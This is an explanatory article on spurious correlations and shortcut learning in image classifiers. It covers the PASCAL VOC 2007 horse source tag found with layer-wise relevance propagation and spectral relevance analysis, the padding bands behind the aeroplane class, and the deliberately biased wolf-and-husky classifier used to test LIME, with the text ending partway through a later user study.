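# Spurious correlations in well-known image datasets: the horse source tag, the snowy wolf and other documented cases

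## What is a shortcut in an image dataset?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "horse", "car" or "sheep", from a fixed list. Some classifiers find the right label by relying on something that only happens to accompany the object in the pictures they are given. For instance, a classifier may identify cows by the grass they stand on, and then fail with a cow on a beach. Machine learning researchers call such a rule a shortcut, and the link between grass and cows in the pictures a spurious correlation. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can pass the usual tests and fail only later, when people use it on pictures from somewhere else.

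### Training and testing

To build an image classifier, developers collect pictures, people label each one, and a learning algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its output matches the labels on as many pictures as possible. The classifier gets no instructions other than these labels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that a model trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds receives pictures and labels but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird.

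A classifier could do well on its training pictures by memorising them, so developers score it on pictures kept out of training, called the held-out test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the procedure "one simple trick": split the data, allow any method on the training set, and rank the competing models by their results on the test set.

One example is PASCAL VOC 2007, a photograph collection on which research groups competed. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, by its makers Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, describes how they retrieved 500,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They annotated 9,963 of them for twenty kinds of object, then divided these into 5,011 for training and tuning and 4,952 for the test. Horses appear in 287 pictures of the training part and 274 of the test part. The organisers withheld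 the test labels until the competition was over so that entrants could not tune their methods to them. This was a sensible precaution, but it did nothing about peculiarities shared by the two parts, which came from the same downloads.

A test score has an exact meaning. Let f be the classifier, and let ℓ(f(x), y) be the penalty for its answer on a picture x with label y, say 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of such tests, distinguish two quantities. The empirical error is the average penalty over the n pictures of the test set:

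R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The expected error is the average over the whole population from which the test pictures came:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

A classifier's empirical error, its error on the test pictures, is a sound estimate of its expected error if the classifier is independent of those pictures, the pictures are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. None of these conditions concerns how the classifier reaches its answers. The estimate also applies only to pictures from that distribution. A good score on photographs that Flickr returned for a list of keywords in January 2007 suggests that the classifier will do well on similar photographs, but further argument is needed to show that it can recognise horses in general.

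### Cues and correlations

A cue is any feature of an image that a model can use, whether or not it belongs to the object, such as a horse's mane or the fence behind the horse. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in a dataset but not in the situations where the model is meant to be used. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation and still scores well on the usual test. Not every model trained on a dataset uses the spurious correlations in it, so finding one in the data doesn't show that a particular model has learned a shortcut.

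Statisticians use "spurious" in another sense, for any correlation in which neither thing causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the phase of the moon, so a statistician would call their correlation spurious, even though it is stable and one can predict the other fairly well. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found this causal sense in only 12. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that the correlation does not carry over to new data. In 104 papers the complaint was that the cue is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that relying on it does harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it (a paper could count more than once).

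The definition given above belongs with the 126, and Bell and Wang's objection applies to it too. Researchers rarely specify which new data they mean, and no correlation holds in all conceivable data. Whether a cue is spurious therefore depends on the task. The water behind a bird is irrelevant if the task is to name the bird, but the model should use it if the task is to name the habitat. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that the bird's own features would then be the spurious cue.

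### Why a shared pool hides a shortcut

Suppose someone wants to train a classifier to tell teapots from kettles, and collects 1,000 pictures of each. Most of the teapot pictures come from people photographing their breakfast, and 900 of the teapots stand on a checked tablecloth, compared with 100 of the kettles. The collector randomly splits the pictures into a training half and a test half. Each half will have about 500 teapots, about 450 of them on a tablecloth, and about 500 kettles, about 50 of them on a tablecloth.

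The rule "tablecloth means teapot, no tablecloth means kettle" ignores the object itself. In the training half, it correctly labels 450 teapots and 450 kettles, or 900 pictures in 1,000. It correctly labels 900 in 1,000 in the test half too, because the shuffle spread the tablecloths evenly between the halves. A classifier that uses the shape of the spout and handle, and errs on one picture in ten wherever the picture comes from, would get the same scores.

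| 1,000 pictures from | Teapots on a cloth (of 500) | Kettles on a cloth (of 500) | Tablecloth rule: right answers | Shape rule: right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the training half | 450 | 50 | 900 | 900 |
| the test half | 450 | 50 | 900 | 900 |
| a shop catalogue | 250 | 250 | 500 | 900 |
| a house where kettles get the cloth | 50 | 450 | 100 | 900 |

The two rules are equally accurate on the test half. The tablecloth rule does no better than chance on the catalogue pictures, and far worse than chance in the last house.

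A larger test set from the same pool would only give the collector a more precise estimate of how often the tablecloth rule is right in that pool. The sampling error on a score of 90% is about one percentage point with 1,000 pictures and about a tenth of a point with 100,000.

The evidence against the tablecloth rule in the test half is the 50 teapots without a cloth and the 50 kettles with one. The tablecloth rule gets all 100 wrong, while the shape rule gets about 90 right. The overall score hides this difference because it averages these images with the rest, and scoring them separately requires someone to think of tablecloths and record which images contain them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this separate scoring a stratified evaluation. They list it beside tests on data that differ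 from the training data in a chosen way, and tests that alter a picture and compare the model's outputs before and after. If every teapot had stood on a cloth and no kettle had, separate scoring would be useless, since the test half would contain no exceptions.

Developers often use another set of held-back pictures, the validation set, to choose between versions of a model, and this set usually comes from the same pool too. Delzer and Bender (2026) observe in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a model that uses a shortcut keeps its high score throughout model selection.

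The teapot example is invented, but Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) ran a small experiment with the same design in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer depended on shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had been classifying by location. Classifying by shape would have done just as well on the original test, and so would counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars.

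A model's design partly determines which of the available rules it learns. The network in the star-and-moon experiment connected every pixel to every unit of its first layer. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut. The rule can also depend on chance, since D'Amour and colleagues found that training runs that differ only in the random numbers used to start them can produce models with different shortcuts and equal test scores. When several cues predict the label, neural networks tend to learn those that are easy to fit, which in pictures are often background textures, colour casts or watermarks, according to Delzer and Bender.

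### Clever Hans

Reaching a right answer for the wrong reason is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans belonged to a Mr. von Osten and answered questions by tapping a hoof. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men found no trickery, and by then the horse had also answered strangers in its owner's absence. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled tests in October and November 1904 (retellings often give 1907), as part of an investigation led by Carl Stumpf. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) reports that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% when nobody present knew it. To test addition, two men each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that neither knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters knew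 the answer. With large blinders on, the horse was right 89% of the time if it could see the questioner and 6% if it could not. Pfungst found that the signal was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number.

Hans had also succeeded with strangers, but they knew the answers too, so the cue was still present in what had looked like a fair test on new cases. Pfungst exposed the cue by removing it. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) use the horse's name for image classifiers whose good test scores depend on a spurious correlation.

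### Three kinds of case

Some stories about shortcuts are anecdotes without a source. They pass from one talk or article to the next, and nobody produces the pictures, the model or the measurements. The best-known, which Geirhos and colleagues call the "tank legend", is about a network for spotting tanks. Such an anecdote might be true, but it doesn't count as evidence until someone traces it to an experiment.

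Researchers plant other shortcuts deliberately. They build a spurious correlation into the pictures and train a model on them, typically to test whether people or software can detect or remove the shortcut. One example is the classifier in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) that predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow. Planting a shortcut is convenient because the researchers know in advance what there is to find. It can show that a model will use a cue when the correlation is strong enough, but it doesn't show how often such correlations arise when nobody plants them.

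Some shortcuts are found in existing datasets, whose makers did not put them there on purpose. The standard example is the source tag, a photo archive's copyright mark on some of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007. Delzer and Bender name the horse tag and the snowy wolf in a single sentence as popular examples, so a reader could mistake them for the same kind of evidence. A found case is more informative about ordinary practice than one built on purpose, but it is harder to prove, because someone has to show both that the cue goes with the label in the data and that the model uses it. The search often begins with a heatmap, which shows how much each pixel or region contributed to a model's output. An attribution method computes these contributions, and different methods can give different heatmaps for the same picture and model.

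## What did the horse classifier learn?

*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) compared two image classifiers on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. One was a deep neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, a design from before deep learning that summarises local image patches statistically and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The two scored almost the same on horses. On some horse pictures, though, the network's heatmap was strongest on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was strongest in the lower left corner, where the only notable feature was the source tag.

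The first author, Sebastian Bach, later took the surname Lapuschkin, so the paper's conference version is cited as Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016). In their 2019 paper on Clever Hans predictors, Lapuschkin and colleagues described the case at greater length, adding further tests and a method for finding many such shortcuts at once.

### Twenty yes-or-no questions

Everingham and colleagues ran the 2007 competition as twenty separate two-class problems, one for each kind of object, because a photograph can contain several kinds at once. A picture of a rider passing a parked car is a positive example for "person", "horse" and "car". The horse classifier only had to give each picture a score for how confident it was that the picture contained a horse. Some retellings wrongly describe a model that had to tell horses from cars.

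Horses appear in 274 of the 4,952 test pictures, so a program that always answers "no horse" is right 94% of the time. The organisers therefore scored entrants by average precision, which depends on the order in which a classifier ranks the pictures. Sort the test pictures by confidence, highest first, and go down the list. At each point, precision is the share of pictures so far that contain a horse, and recall is the share of all the horse pictures that have turned up so far. Average precision is the mean of eleven precision values:

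AP = (1/11) Σ p(r), for r = 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1

Here p(r) is the highest precision at any point in the list where recall is at least r. A classifier that ranks all horse pictures above all the others scores 100%, and a random order scores about 6%.

Over all twenty classes, the Fisher vector classifier averaged 59.99 and the deep network 72.12. On horses they scored 80.45 and 81.60, which Lapuschkin and colleagues treat as no significant difference. The other animals in the dataset make the horse result look odd:

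| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 | 1.15 |
| Cow | 47.60 | 61.10 | 13.50 |
| Cat | 59.92 | 81.10 | 21.18 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 | 24.46 |
| Dog | 42.28 | 76.17 | 33.89 |
| Bird | 45.90 | 80.77 | 34.87 |
| All 20 classes | 59.99 | 72.12 | 12.13 |

One method did badly on cows and sheep but was nearly as good as a deep network on horses, which is hard to explain. In hindsight this was a weak hint that something was wrong, because the two models also came within a point of each other on chairs and sofas, where both did poorly.

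### From picture to Fisher vector

The Fisher vector classifier works in a fixed sequence of steps, and only the last uses the labels. Lapuschkin and colleagues built theirs with a public toolkit and trained it on the VOC 2007 training data.

The program first shrinks each picture so that no side is longer than 480 pixels, and discards the colour. It then lays a dense grid of points over the picture and computes a SIFT descriptor at each one, which is a list of 128 numbers recording how strongly the brightness changes, and in which directions, in each cell of a small square patch around the point. The program does this at four patch sizes, then compresses each descriptor to 80 numbers.

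The program then builds a vocabulary of typical patches by fitting a Gaussian mixture model, a sum of 256 bell-shaped distributions, to descriptors from the whole training set. Each distribution, or component, represents a common type of patch, which might be a horizontal edge or a stretch of fine texture. A new patch can belong partly to several components.

The Fisher vector records how the patches of one picture differ from these typical patches. Let x₁, …, x_N be the descriptors of the picture, and let component k have weight π_k, mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k. Let γ_t(k) be the share of descriptor x_t that belongs to component k. The program computes two lists of 80 numbers for each component:

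u_k = 1/(N√π_k) · Σ_t γ_t(k) · (x_t − μ_k)/σ_k

v_k = 1/(N√(2π_k)) · Σ_t γ_t(k) · [((x_t − μ_k)/σ_k)² − 1]

The first list gives the average deviation from the typical patch, and the second shows whether the patches vary more or less than usual. With 256 components, this makes 2 × 80 × 256 = 40,960 numbers.

So far the summary contains no information about where anything is. To add some, the program uses a spatial pyramid: it computes a separate Fisher vector for the whole picture, for each of three horizontal strips and for each of the four quarters. Strung together, the eight vectors have 327,680 entries. After some rescaling, they go to a linear support vector machine, which multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results:

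f(x) = Σ_d w_d φ_d(x) + b

Each of the twenty classes has its own weights, and a high value of f means "horse" for the horse classifier.

The spatial pyramid mattered because it gives every region its own entries, so the learning algorithm can give a large weight to a certain kind of patch in the lower left quarter and no weight to the same kind of patch elsewhere. A printed mark suits this design well because its letters have sharp edges, look nearly the same in every picture and sit in nearly the same place, whereas a horse's outline changes with every pose and the horse can appear anywhere in the picture.

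### From the output back to the pixels

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) had introduced that July in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. *Analyzing Classifiers* extended it to Fisher vectors. LRP divides the model's output among the pixels, so that each pixel p of a picture x gets a relevance R_p and the relevances of all pixels sum to the output:

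Σ_p R_p = f(x)

This is the conservation rule. To reach the pixels, LRP goes backwards through the calculation one stage at a time. If a quantity j has relevance R_j, and the quantities that went into it made contributions z_ij, then each input i receives a proportional share:

R_{i←j} = (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) · R_j

Suppose the horse score is 0.8 and two quantities contributed to it in a 3 to 1 ratio. Their relevances are then 0.6 and 0.2. If two image patches contributed equally to the first quantity, each gets a relevance of 0.3. Relevance can be negative for parts of the image that counted against the label.

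The method traces the Fisher vector classifier's output back to the pixels in three stages. It first divides the output among the 327,680 entries of the Fisher vector, according to how much each added to the sum. It then passes each entry's relevance to the local descriptors, and finally spreads each descriptor's relevance evenly over the pixels of its patch. This even spreading makes the heatmaps blurrier than the network's, so the difference in sharpness doesn't indicate which model has learned more about horses.

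The conservation rule doesn't hold exactly in practice. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator in the formula is close to zero and the relevances become very large. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents this but absorbs some of the relevance, so the pixel scores no longer sum to the output. *Analyzing Classifiers* acknowledges that this is true of the setting used for its heatmaps.

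Lapuschkin and colleagues also averaged the heatmaps over all horse pictures. For the Fisher vector classifier, relevance was concentrated along the bottom and in the bottom left corner, while for the deep network it lay around the centre. The Fisher vector classifier therefore relied on the tag in more than one or two pictures.

### A fifth of the horses

When the researchers went back to the dataset, they found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of roughly 20% of the horse pictures, in both the training and test sets. The tagged pictures came from a single horse-themed online archive. Nobody had reported the tags in almost a decade, although VOC was one of the most widely used benchmarks. Lapuschkin and colleagues suppose that people missed the tags because they were looking at the horses.

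The papers give the share of horse pictures that carry the tag, but not the number. A fifth would be about 57 of the 287 horse pictures in the training set and about 55 of the 274 in the test set. The benefit to a classifier of using the tag alone can also only be estimated. Suppose exactly 55 test pictures carry the tag and all of them show horses (the paper describes the tags as distinctive of horse pictures but gives no count for other classes). The rule "tag means horse, no tag means no horse" would then find 55 of the 274 horse pictures without false alarms. Accuracy would rise only from 94.5%, the result of always answering "no horse", to 95.6%.

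The rule gets much more credit under average precision. If it ranks the 55 tagged pictures first and the other 4,897 in random order, precision is perfect up to a recall of 0.2, which covers three of the eleven values in the formula. Precision then falls to about 12% at a recall of 0.3 and 6% at the end of the list.

| Order of the test pictures | Average precision on "horse" |
| --- | --- |
| Random | about 6 (estimate) |
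| Tagged pictures first, the rest at random | 30 to 33 (estimate) |
| Fisher vector classifier | 80.45 |
| Deep network | 81.60 |

A rule that ignores the animal would thus have scored roughly 30, which is more than the Fisher vector classifier scored on bottles (27.64). But the classifier scored about 80 on horses. Four in five horse pictures have no tag, and it must have ranked most of those well too, so the common summary that the model had learned to detect only a copyright notice can't be right.

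The estimate doesn't show how much of the score of 80.45 depended on the tag, because some of the tagged horses might have ranked high without it. Measuring this would require editing the tag out of every test picture and computing the score again, and neither paper gives such a figure.

### Taking the tag off, and putting it on a car

A heatmap is only a clue to what a model relies on, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also ran intervention tests in which they changed the source tag and left the rest of the image alone.

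They edited the source tag out of a picture that the Fisher vector classifier had correctly labelled as a horse. The classifier no longer detected a horse. The relevance in the corner of the heatmap disappeared, and the rest looked the same. The deep network's output and heatmap hardly changed.

For the reverse test, Lapuschkin and colleagues made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The horse classifier correctly rejected it, but reported a horse after they pasted in the tag. Their main text describes this as a change of prediction from "car" to "horse", which may be where the idea of a horse-against-car task comes from. According to their supplement, however, the test used the horse classifier, and its answer changed from no to yes. That result doesn't show whether the separate car classifier still found a car.

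Together the two tests are strong evidence, because they show the cue working in both directions. The model missed a real horse when the tag was removed and detected a horse in a picture of a car when the tag was added. But the tests are small. The paper illustrates them with individual pictures and doesn't count how many of the hundred or so tagged horses go undetected without their tags. Its description of the effect also varies. In a caption, the ability to recognise the horse disappears with the tag, while in the main text the decision is "significantly" weakened. A car in a garage would have been a harder test than the car in a meadow, because grass is a common background for horses and may already have brought the picture close to the threshold before the tag was added.

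The researchers divided all the horse pictures in the test set into those with the tag and those without, and measured what share of each group the models found. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the deep network. Other differences between the two groups probably don't explain this result. The tagged pictures come from one archive and might, for example, be better lit, but such a difference would probably have helped the network as well.

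### Sorting the heatmaps

Looking at heatmaps one by one is slow, and a person looking at hundreds can easily miss a pattern. Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed a method for sorting them, called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It is based on the idea that pictures a model classifies by the same cue will have similar heatmaps, even if the pictures look different.

SpRAy starts with an LRP heatmap for every picture of a class and reduces each heatmap to a 20 by 20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell. It then links each heatmap to the few most similar ones. The researchers used log(n) neighbours for n pictures, which is five or six for the 274 horse pictures. The links form a network, which SpRAy then searches for groups of heatmaps with many links to each other and few to the rest.

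The mathematics for this is spectral clustering. Let W be a table with a 1 for each linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair, and let D be a table with the number of links of each heatmap on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix L = D − W is the graph Laplacian. If the heatmaps fall into separate groups with no links between them, the number of groups equals the number of eigenvalues of L that are exactly zero. Real groups usually have some links between them, so the eigenvalues are only close to zero. The sign to look for is a run of very small eigenvalues followed by a jump, which the researchers call an eigengap. (They used a rescaled version of L, so that classes of different sizes are comparable.)

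The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps jumped after the third and fourth. Lapuschkin and colleagues identify four strategies in these heatmaps. In one group of pictures, the relevance was on a horse and its rider, and in another it was on wooden hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. In the remaining two groups, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones, it was on the source tag. The tag probably accounts for two groups because SpRAy resizes all heatmaps to the same shape, which shifts the corner of an upright picture differently from that of a wide one.

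The same analysis of the raw horse photographs produced only one group. The tag covers so few pixels that it barely affects how similar two photographs are, but it dominates the heatmaps. The deep network's horse heatmaps also formed a single group.

The horse result was more a check of the method than a discovery, since the researchers already knew about the tag. The result was encouraging. When they ranked all twenty classes by their second-smallest eigenvalue for the Fisher vector classifier, horses came out lowest, followed by boats, which the classifier recognised by the water, and then there was a clear gap. SpRAy only groups the heatmaps, and a person still has to look at a group and notice that its members have a hurdle in common, although the paper states that SpRAy finds the strategies without human interaction.

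A model can do better on pictures with hurdles without relying on the hurdles. Many of the horse pictures without a tag come from riding competitions, and when the researchers split the test pictures by whether they contained a hurdle, both models seemed to do better with hurdles. For the deep network, however, the heatmaps were brightest on the horse and the rider's knees, and the hurdle received little relevance. Photographers at a competition often catch the horse from the front in mid-jump, so it fills a tall, narrow part of the frame. The network found every horse in the group with the tallest and narrowest outlines. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that it responded to the jumping horse, and that the hurdle just happened to be in the same pictures. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on the heatmaps, since they report no test in which they erased the hurdles.

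### Aeroplanes and blue borders

SpRAy revealed something new about the deep network, which until then had looked like the sound model of the two. In a small group of heatmaps for the class "aeroplane", the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the picture. The researchers had missed this when they went through the heatmaps of all twenty classes by hand.

The researchers had created the edges themselves. The network accepts only square pictures, so they had scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the missing strips by repeating the border pixels. A photograph of an aeroplane in flight has plain sky at its border, so the filling became a smooth blue band. In the training data, smooth bands at the top and bottom were correlated with the label "aeroplane", and the network learned this correlation.

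To test this, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the pictures square in other ways and recorded how the network's aeroplane score changed on average. They tried mirroring the picture at its edge, cropping it, and filling the strips with sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise. For pictures that contained aeroplanes, every alternative lowered the score. Noise lowered it most, a random plain colour less, cropping less still, and sky blue less than cropping. In two example pictures, sky blue raised the score slightly.

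They repeated the test on the pictures without aeroplanes. Mirroring, cropping and noise again lowered the aeroplane score, but adding bands of a suitable plain colour raised it. The effect was larger for the roughly 3,800 wide pictures, which had bands at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 upright ones, which had them at the sides. This fits the explanation, since sky usually fills the top of a photograph and a camera pointed upwards leaves out the ground.

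These tests cover far more pictures than the tag tests, but they measure a milder effect, changes in a score rather than how many pictures changed label. When noise replaced the bands, the relevance within the photograph stayed almost the same, and the researchers note that the network doesn't depend mainly on the border to recognise aeroplanes. However, they expect false alarms if someone points a camera with this model at an empty sky.

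The horse tag was already in the photographs downloaded for VOC, but the blue bands of padding were added during preparation for training. A careful inspection of the original dataset would therefore not have found them.

### Was the deep network immune?

The model that relied on the tag in *Analyzing Classifiers* was the Fisher vector classifier. The deep network passed the test, though people often retell the horse case as a failure of deep learning. The Fisher vector model also can't have won the 2007 PASCAL VOC competition, because the improved Fisher vector technique it used dates from 2010. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an overview by two of the researchers involved, nevertheless calls it the winning method of the PASCAL VOC competition.

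Lapuschkin and colleagues offer several reasons why the two models differed. The spatial pyramid gave the Fisher vector classifier separate entries for each region, which made it easy to learn a cue that always appears in the same place. VOC 2007 is also small and not very varied, so a model trained on it alone has few examples that contradict a convenient rule. The deep network had first been trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, including zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses). It already had filters that responded to the look of such animals, so training on VOC only had to connect them to the label "horse".

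This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because the two models had different training pictures. The Fisher vector classifier was trained on VOC 2007, where a fifth of the horse pictures carry the tag. The researchers adapted the network to VOC's twenty labels using the later VOC 2012 edition, which has about 11,500 training pictures, more than twice as many. They give no count of tags for that edition. If the tag was rarer there, the network was less likely to learn it, regardless of its design or earlier training. Separating these explanations would require training both models on the same pictures, then training the network again without the ImageNet stage.

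Later experiments suggest that a deep network can learn the tag too. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a VGG16, a standard deep network for images, trained on VOC 2007. The researchers used a version of LRP that produces a range of heatmaps for each picture, to reflect uncertainty about the network's weights. They then took the fifth percentile of each pixel's relevance, which is high only if the pixel's relevance is high in about 95% of the heatmaps. Even by this cautious standard, the tag in the bottom left corner of a horse picture was highly relevant. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) revisits the experiment with two horse pictures and finds high relevance on the tag and on a human rider.

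*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports a similar result with a different method. It trained a deep network to treat ImageNet pictures as normal and VOC horse pictures as anomalies, so that the heatmaps should highlight horses and anything else they highlighted would be a Clever Hans effect. In some pictures, the heatmap highlighted only the tag. Bars and fences also received high scores, much as hurdles had with the Fisher vector classifier.

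All three experiments rely on heatmaps of selected pictures, so they are weaker evidence than the edited horse and car images. They are still enough to rule out the reassuring interpretation of the 2015 comparison, that the tag was a problem for older classifiers and deep learning had already solved it.

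## Did the wolf and tank failures really happen?

The wolf classifier existed and relied on snow, but researchers chose its training pictures to make it do so. The other famous story, about a military neural network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks, has no known source. Writers often present both failures as if they were accidents like the horse source tag.

### Snow behind every wolf

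Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin described the wolf classifier in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced the attribution method LIME. They deliberately built the classifier with a known fault to test whether LIME's explanations help people notice that a model has learned the wrong thing.

The researchers hand-picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, with snow behind every wolf and none of the huskies. They used these pictures to train a logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The inputs came from the first max-pooling layer of Inception, a deep network that Google had already trained to recognise objects. This layer is close to the start of the network, where the values still represent simple local features such as edges and colours.

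They then ran the classifier on 60 more pictures. It predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers say they trained this bad classifier "intentionally", to see whether people could detect the fault.

It would have been surprising if the classifier had learned anything other than the snow rule. No training picture contradicted that rule, whereas 100 in every thousand contradicted the tablecloth rule in the teapot example. The classifier also had only twenty training pictures, and features from such an early layer give a linear classifier little to recognise an animal by. These conditions were close to ideal for learning the snow cue. Ordinary datasets are less favourable to such cues, but classifiers trained on them have still come to rely on backgrounds without anyone planning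 it.

The logistic regression learned the snow rule, and Google's neural network only supplied its inputs. Retellings usually say that the neural network learned the rule. The paper's wording encourages this mistake, because one passage describes the snow pattern as something the neural network was using.

### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It explains one prediction at a time and, unlike LRP, needs only the model's outputs. Given an image, LIME first cuts it into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies of the image, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and runs the model on every copy. Finally, it fits a simple linear model that predicts the original model's output from which patches are visible, and shows the user the patches with the largest weights.

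Let x be the picture and f(x) the model's probability for "wolf". Each copy z has a list z′ with a 1 for every visible patch and a 0 for every grey one. The linear model gives each patch j a weight w_j and adds up the weights of the visible patches:

g(z′) = Σ_j w_j z′_j

Copies that resemble the original should count for more, so each copy gets a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original:

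π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The constant σ sets how fast the weight falls. The error of the linear model is the weighted sum of its squared mistakes:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

LIME looks for the linear model that makes this error small while remaining simple enough to read:

ξ(x) = argmin_g [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the penalty Ω is zero if g uses at most K patches and infinite otherwise. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so LIME first selects K patches with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. Explaining one Inception prediction took about ten minutes in 2016.

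Suppose a model labels a husky in the snow as a wolf, and the picture has only four patches: the snow at the bottom, the dog's head, its body and a pale sky. With invented numbers, the model's outputs might be:

| Visible patches | Probability of "wolf" |
| --- | --- |
| Snow, head, body, sky | 0.90 |
| Head, body, sky | 0.20 |
| Snow, body, sky | 0.90 |
| Snow, head, body | 0.75 |
| Snow | 0.70 |
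| Head, body | 0.05 |

Greying out the snow lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.20, so the snow gets a weight of 0.70. The sky gets 0.15 and the body 0.05, while the head gets 0 because hiding it changes nothing. These four weights reproduce all six rows exactly, so in this example it doesn't matter how much each copy counts. Weights rarely fit a real model's outputs exactly. Copies with few grey patches then count more in the fit, and the result describes the model's behaviour only near this one picture.

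Some cues don't fit into patches. The researchers give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no set of visible and hidden patches can explain. Van Busschbach (2023) found another weakness while trying to repeat the wolf experiment for *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University. The original pictures were not available, so van Busschbach collected 15 new ones of each animal, again with snow only in the wolf pictures, and trained a logistic regression directly on the pixel colours of 20 of them.

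This model labelled only seven of the ten test pictures correctly, although they had the same planted correlation. In the pictures of a wolf and of a husky in snow that the model mislabelled as a wolf, LIME mainly highlighted white areas. It also highlighted the wolf's brown leg, probably because most wolves in the set were brown and had a leg in about the same place. For a husky without snow, LIME highlighted nothing. The model predicted "husky" when there was no white at the bottom, and greying out patches never adds white, so every altered copy got the same label and every patch got a weight of zero. LIME can reveal cues that are present, but it could not show here that the model was responding to a missing one.

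The highlighted patches also changed when van Busschbach hid a different random selection of patches, or filled the hidden patches with black instead of grey. A person could still recognise the snow as the cue in each version, but with a less conspicuous cue, such changes could lead to a wrong conclusion.

### Would people have noticed the snow?

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin showed each of 27 people ten pictures with the wolf classifier's predictions. The February 2016 version of *Why Should I Trust You?* describes the participants as graduate students and professors in machine learning and its applications. Eight predictions were right, but a wolf without snow was labelled a husky and a husky in the snow was labelled a wolf. The researchers asked whether people trusted the model to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the same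 pictures with LIME's explanations and repeated the questions. Three independent judges read the answers and decided by majority whether each person had mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small. The paper gives only totals, but these allow a rough check on whether the changes could be due to chance. Only two people failed to name the snow at the end, so at most two dropped the idea and between 13 and 15 added it. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to change it in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 2 would occur about once in 400 studies. The fall in trust could more easily be due to chance. A split at least as uneven would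 occur between once in 64 studies and once in 11, depending on how many people gained trust, which the totals don't show.

The bigger problem is the lack of a control group. Everyone saw the plain pictures first and the explanations second, so some people might have thought of the snow just from looking again or hearing the same question twice. The two mistakes were also a strong hint, since they were the only pictures in which snow and animal didn't match, and 12 people had named the snow without any help. Snow is also large, familiar and easy to name, while many real cues are harder to spot. People saw only a bad model, so the study can't show whether the explanations would have lowered their trust in a good one too.

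Colin, Fel and colleagues later fixed several of these problems in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). They trained a model on a similarly biased set of huskies and wolves and recruited 242 people online. Each person was in one group, which saw the model's answers alone, with heatmaps from one of six attribution methods, or with sham heatmaps unrelated to the model. Everyone then predicted the model's answers to new pictures, without heatmaps. The model got about half of these pictures wrong, so someone who simply recognised the animals would score about 50%.

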